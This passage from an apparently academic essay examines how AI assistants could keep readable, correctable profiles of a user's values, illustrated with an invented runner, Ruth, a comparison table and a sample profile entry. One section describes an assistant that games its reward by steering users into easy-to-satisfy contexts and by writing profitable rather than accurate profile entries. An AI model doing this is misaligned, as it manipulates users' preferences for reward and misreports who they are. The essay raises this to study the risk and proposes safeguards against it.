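Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem over how a person's preferences change over time. This forces a designer to model the assistant's influence on those preferences. They point out that measuring satisfaction alone can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has taught them to want what it offers. But somebody still has to decide which changes are good, and Ruth may not want anyone else controlling how her preferences change.

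Written profiles can make the problem worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system whose total reward is

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ),

where cₜ is the context at time t, such as the user's current instructions. The system gains by moving the user into contexts where reward is easy to get. A value profile is a context of this kind. If an assistant both writes Ruth's profile and earns reward for satisfying it, then "likes things simple" is a more profitable entry than "wants to be there for her father".

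They suggest building systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences, but they say it is still unclear how to do this at scale. An easier precaution would be to train the profile writer separately, require Ruth's approval for changes and keep the old versions. She could then compare February's profile with May's and see which conversations came in between, but not whether she would have changed without them.

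### A profile that is wrong but sounds right

Letting Ruth correct her profile only helps if she notices the mistakes. The SynthesizeMe check suggests that noticing them could be difficult, since almost half of the personas seemed to match a randomly chosen user. Hardly anybody would object to a description as general as "appreciates clear, well-organised answers".

Tan and colleagues interpret one of their own example profiles in two incompatible ways. In the text, they say BLUE recognised that a shopper mainly wants practical workwear, and they criticise rival profiles for overemphasising children's clothes. In the caption to the same example, they say BLUE spotted the children's clothes and correctly predicted a baby item. People reading their own profiles could also interpret them in incompatible ways.

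There is little direct evidence on whether people accept false profiles of themselves. In a related experiment reported in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people designing a chatbot saw a diagram of the personality it would have, based on the model's activations. The diagram increased trust but didn't change how people revised their designs. It described a chatbot's traits rather than a user's values, but the result suggests that people can find a display convincing without using it to correct anything.

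Klingefjord and colleagues ask people about real choices, because it is harder to tell a detailed story about a value one has never lived by. This should help against slogans, but it helps less against a flattering card. Their survey also asked only about values that participants had themselves submitted or voted for. If people felt equally well represented by a stranger's card, the 89.1 per cent figure would mean very little.

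A system could run that test on Ruth by showing her two profiles, her own and one written for another runner her age, and asking which is hers. It could also check whether her profile predicts what she says she would do if visiting hours moved to the morning of her long run. The system would need to ask her before showing her the profile, because reading that she always puts her father first might change her answer.

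Ruth can also be wrong about herself. If she deletes an entry that predicted her choices well, the assistant might reasonably ask about it once. After that it should follow her version, for the same reason that it was attractive to defer to her preferences.

### The four forms compared

The table sets each way of representing Ruth against the five conditions for a usable memory.

| Condition | Reward weights | Activations | Memory statements | Value profile |
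|---|---|---|---|---|
| It persists | Yes, until retraining | For one conversation | Yes | Yes, and it can move to another model |
| She can read and correct it | No, she can only make more choices | Only through probes or decoders, which make mistakes | Yes, if the product shows the entries | Yes, but she may miss errors |
| It records scope and priority | No scope; priorities only as trade-offs | Unknown for values | Rarely | It can, but current methods seldom do |
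| It follows change | Slowly, since old choices count as much as new ones | Quickly, but readings can drift | Often fails to drop old entries | Only if somebody rewrites it; barely tested |
| It affects behaviour when it should | It affects every score, relevant or not | Sometimes, as steering shows | Often unused or used in the wrong place | It changes predicted ratings; effects on advice are largely untested |

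Value profiles best meet the condition on correction and have the most potential to meet those on scope and priority. They have no advantage on the last condition, because a profile enters the prompt the same way as any other memory.

### A sample entry

An entry about Ruth's father could look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | While her father is ill, being with him matters more to Ruth than finishing the marathon. |
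| Evidence | 14 February: "I'd rather miss the race than not be there." She moved two long runs to keep Sunday visits. |
| Scope | Plans that take up her time or take her away from home, including training, travel and work trips. Not factual questions, spreadsheets or the style of replies. |
| Priority | Above the marathon and work trips. Against her own health: not settled, so ask. |
| Date | Written 14 February, revised 2 March. Review after the race, or if she mentions a change in his condition. |
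| Confirmation | Ruth edited the claim on 2 March, replacing "her family" with "her father". |

Software can already fill in the date, and a memory system that saves the user's own words can supply the quotation. Finding the two moved runs is harder because the system has to connect several conversations in which she may never have mentioned a reason.

All three methods in this section can draft a claim, but an interview is the most likely to produce this one, because profiles inferred from her choices between replies would mostly describe the style she likes. Her confirmation is easy to record, and her edit is better evidence than a click on "looks right" because it shows she read the sentence closely enough to disagree with part of it.

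Value cards come with contexts, which give a first draft of the scope. A language model could also propose the exclusions, but models have a poor record of recognising irrelevant preferences, which is a reason to have Ruth check the proposed exclusions.

Current methods are least able to fill in the priority field. Reward weights turn priority into a rate of exchange, and the moral graph records what most participants thought. Sorensen and colleagues leave open how a decoder should handle conflicting values within one profile. The system has Ruth's own words on priority for the marathon but none for her health, so if she asks whether to keep sleeping in a chair at the hospital, the most useful part of the entry is the instruction to ask her.
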